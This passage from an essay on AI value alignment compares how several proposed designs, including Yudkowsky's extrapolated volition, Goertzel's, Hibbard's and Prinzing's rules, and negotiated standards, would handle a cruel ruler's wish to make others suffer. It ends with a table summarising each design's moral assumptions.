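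Yudkowsky thinks the programmers would tell the American to extrapolate his wishes, in case more knowledge corrects him, and to include all of humanity, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. The programmers may expect everyone to come round to Islam after enough thought, while the American expects something else. Each side can accept the procedure because it expects the result to confirm its own views.

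The argument depends on the programmers' fear that they might be wrong, which Yudkowsky builds into the story. Caligula may have no such fear. If Street is right that Caligula's reasons follow from his own values, there may be no moral mistake for him to worry about. He might still bargain with rivals who could otherwise defeat him, but if he is already winning, he has no reason to share control. Yudkowsky does not know whether programmers as cautious as those in his story would still have something to fight over.

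### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky suggests that, before anyone starts the AI for good, a "Last Judge" who is especially tolerant and broad-minded might look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. With only that answer to give, the judge could stop a world in which people torture innocent minds but could not redesign it. The same limit, which Yudkowsky summarizes as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," would apply to the programmers.

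The judge will have trouble telling moral progress from disaster. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have found much of it horrifying, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. If the judge rejects whatever shocks her, she may reject something her descendants would be right to value, but a clever justification could lead her to approve something terrible if she accepts whatever the AI can explain.

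If the first attempt fails, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers at least three tries. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. On a later try, they might extrapolate an idealised person with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary population of unusually nice people. These versions would exclude Caligula from the start, but the programmers would have to decide what niceness is, and Yudkowsky designed the original procedure to avoid that kind of decision.

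### Giving everyone their own wish

An AI could instead follow each person's extrapolated volition separately, so that no majority could impose its values on anyone. The correspondent who worried about rights favoured something like this. It seems a natural choice for anyone who cares about self-determination, and it would protect the prisoner from the onlookers, as long as his wishes decide what happens to him.

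Yudkowsky's main objection to letting everyone go their own way from the start is that it would be irreversible. Nobody could later change the rules about how people's wishes interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right forever. If humanity decides things together instead, it can still vote later to let everyone go their own way. He admits that if libertarians are correct, he is wrong to allow a majority to coerce anyone, but he is not sure they are.

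He also doubts that the AI could follow everyone's own wishes. A six-month-old baby does not want to become an adult. If the AI extrapolated only what is in the baby's mind, it might produce a very clever infant that never grows up, which would distress its parents. Someone with severe Alzheimer's disease may no longer want to be rescued, though the rest of us would want that for her. In both cases, other people's wishes seem to matter even when the person does not share them.

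An AI might give Caligula a private world where he can do as he likes and nobody from outside has to live, but he will want to fill it with creatures that can suffer. These creatures did not exist when the AI divided up the world, so the AI could not take their wishes into account. To stop him, the designer needs a rule that nobody may create a mind in order to torture it, and the designer will never get that rule from Caligula's own volition.

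### Consistency and wisdom

Goertzel's principle is to maximise happiness, growth and choice. When two beings' wills conflict, he says the AI should side with the one whose choice leads to greater happiness and growth in the universe. It will usually side with Caligula's victims, since he makes so many of them miserable. But if the 600 onlookers' small pleasures add up to more happiness than the prisoner loses, the rule favours the onlookers unless the humiliation holds back growth. Unlike Harsanyi's, Goertzel's rule does not exclude pleasure taken in someone's pain.

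Goertzel thinks compassion follows from his three values, because being good to others generally gets them to contribute to joy and growth. He also thinks compassion evolved in small tribes, where each person was safer if the others were alive and healthy. By his own account, this explains only moderate compassion. The Mafioso, who is kind to his friends and merciless to outsiders, already has about as much compassion as life in a tribe requires.

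Goertzel's discussion of Smigrodzki's meta-ethics shows how little consistency can do to exclude cruelty. Smigrodzki's original proposal concerned rules that people will accept. He later made it more abstract, and Goertzel rephrases the later version as advice to create goals, along with rules that will achieve them if people follow them. Goertzel then offers an "ethical" system that is rational and consistent and, as far as he can tell, satisfies the later version. But he thinks hardly anyone except the occasional psychopath has ever accepted this system, so it fails the original proposal.

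The original version excludes the psychopath only because most people are not like him. In a town made up of the 600 onlookers and the prisoner, nearly everyone might accept a rule that permits the humiliation. Whether the rule stands then depends on whose acceptance counts and whether one refusal is enough to block it.

Goertzel also discusses whether an AI should aim at what people would wish to be if they were wiser. He objects that "wiser" needs a standard beyond what people are or wish they were. His example is belief in God, which he considers harmful but most people count among the good parts of human nature. To decide whether wiser people would keep that belief, the AI would have to adopt either Goertzel's standard or the majority's.

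Yudkowsky partly agrees. He says you can't ask how you would define "flongy", a word he made up, if you were flongier. But you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then ask that wiser version of yourself for a better definition, and so on. Each step starts from a judgement the person already makes, which avoids the circularity for someone who starts with decent values. If Caligula went through the same steps, he might come to define a wise man as a better torturer.

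The philosopher Steve Petersen (not the Petersen who criticised Sumner) finds the same difficulty in machines. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) explains that learning means correcting something by a standard. If a machine corrects its final goal, the standard it uses must be its real final goal, so it seems that no machine can learn its final goal. Petersen's solution is to give the machine a goal vague enough to be filled in. For example, Dickens's miser Scrooge might always have wanted happiness, and have learned that he would find it in good cheer and not in hoarding money.

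The machine fills in its goal by looking for the version that best fits everything else it believes and wants. Petersen compares this to planning wedding tables, where the host tries different arrangements until as many guests as possible sit with people they like. He adds that nobody can seek coherence for its own sake, because there must already be aims to fit together. His own proposal starts the machine with several simple ones. Scrooge could change because his miserly life fitted badly with other things he wanted. Caligula has no such reason to change, because his aims already fit together perfectly.

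### Whether improved values would agree

Hibbard doubts that humanity's extrapolated wishes would converge, because a prediction covers many possible futures and a single set of wishes may not suit them all. Hibbard also objects that if Yudkowsky's AI finds no agreement, it stops safely, but this does not prevent someone else from building a different AI.

Hibbard's alternative combines everyone's happiness into one value, counts unhappiness more heavily than happiness, and keeps the machine in continuing contact with people. We can apply this to the prisoner by multiplying his loss by *k*:

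600 × 0.01 − 5*k* = 6 − 5*k*.

The machine spares him if *k*, the weight it gives to unhappiness, is greater than 1.2. At *k* = 2, humiliating him scores −4, but with 1,200 onlookers the score rises to 12 − 10 = +2 and the machine goes ahead. A heavier weight on suffering raises the number of onlookers required, but it doesn't limit how much harm to him a large enough crowd can justify.

Even kind people might not converge on the same values. Suppose Anna cares only about preventing suffering and Ben cares only about spreading life. Today they agree on almost every practical question. For example, both support vaccination and oppose torture. Then an AI offers to fill an empty planet with wild animals. Ben is delighted, but Anna thinks of the animals that will starve or be eaten. Further thought might reconcile them, or it might make each more consistent and push them further apart.

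Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, expects people's improved wishes to agree on basic needs such as food and shelter but on little else. Neo-Nazis want to thwart other people, and he finds it hard to imagine even their improved selves bearing much goodwill towards their opponents. An AI that acts only where everyone agrees could then do little good. Agreement would not guarantee a good result either. Prinzing quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that goodness may be a rare ingredient of human nature and that refining what people want could produce "toxic sludge".

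Nobody knows how far people's values would converge, because no one has extrapolated a person's wishes in this way. But protection from Caligula requires little convergence, because Anna and Ben can disagree about the empty planet and still both vote against torture.

### An AI that loves everyone equally

Prinzing would instruct a powerful AI to love all people equally, meaning that it would care about each person's well-being for that person's own sake. If two friends you love equally fall out and one wants you to ruin the other, you will refuse because you love the other friend too. If both insist that you take sides, he thinks the most loving course is probably to withdraw from both. By the same reasoning, the AI would refuse to torture anyone for Caligula, even though it loves him.

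What else the AI should do for Caligula depends on whether a cruel life is bad for the person who lives it. If Badhwar is right that well-being is happiness in a worthwhile life, an AI that loves Caligula has a reason to reform him for his own good. If Heathwood is right that getting what we want is good for us, the AI has to restrain Caligula for his victims' sake and accept that this makes him worse off. Prinzing expects a superintelligent AI to understand well-being better than we do, and thinks people mostly agree about what is good for a person even when they disagree about why. People seem to agree about health and friendship, but not about whether cruelty is bad for a contented tyrant.

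An AI that loves the prisoner and the 600 onlookers equally, and adds up their interests, will humiliate the prisoner. Prinzing would answer that loving people does not mean maximising the total of their interests. A surgeon who killed a healthy patient to save five others with his organs could not plausibly claim to have loved him. This answer gives the right result for the prisoner and for the neighbour who loses his hearing. But it does so by limiting what you may do to someone you love, and a designer could include that limit without mentioning love.

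### Agreed standards instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AIs should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. An AI that keeps Caligula's accounts, for example, might have to follow rules for accountants that forbid hiding payments to torturers. It could obey these rules without predicting what a wiser Caligula would want or deciding whether his life is going well.

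This approach requires less of people than extrapolated volition does, since they can agree on rules while their values remain far apart. Anna and Ben might both accept that stocking a planet with animals requires a public decision. Requiring consent from everyone affected would also protect the prisoner, because he could block the spectacle by refusing, however many people wanted to watch.

But if everyone has to consent, Caligula can refuse too. He could not make the AI torture anyone, but he could block a rule that allows it to rescue his victims. Designers could dismiss his refusal as unreasonable, but that brings back a moral judgement about which objections count. They could instead require only majority consent, but then the prisoner may be outvoted. And a Caligula powerful enough not to need anyone's cooperation has no reason to negotiate.

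The fairness of agreed standards also depends on who agrees on them. Slaveholders, for example, have often agreed on rules among themselves. Babies, people not yet born and the creatures in Caligula's private world cannot negotiate, so somebody else has to decide that their suffering matters.

The designs can be compared by what each does with Caligula and by the moral judgement it relies on:

| Design | Treatment of Caligula | Moral assumption |
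|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of preferences | Counts his desire for suffering by its strength | Every satisfaction counts, whatever it is for |
| Exclusion of malice (Harsanyi, Russell) | Ignores that desire but counts his others | Malice gives nobody a claim on help |
| Weighted happiness (Hibbard) | Counts his pleasure, but counts his victims' misery more heavily | Enough happiness can outweigh any suffering |
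| Conflict rule (Goertzel) | Sides with his victims if that brings more happiness and growth | Results for the universe decide between opposed wills |
| Humanity's extrapolated wishes (Yudkowsky) | Leaves his aim intact and relies on other people's wishes to block it | Everyone's improved wishes count, and most people would oppose him |
| Each person's own wishes | Gives him a world of his own | People may do as they like within their own sphere |
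| Equal love (Prinzing) | Cares for him but refuses to hurt anyone for him | Everyone's well-being matters equally, with limits on what one may do to a person |
| Agreed standards | Refuses whatever help the standards forbid | The right people have a say, and their agreement is fair |
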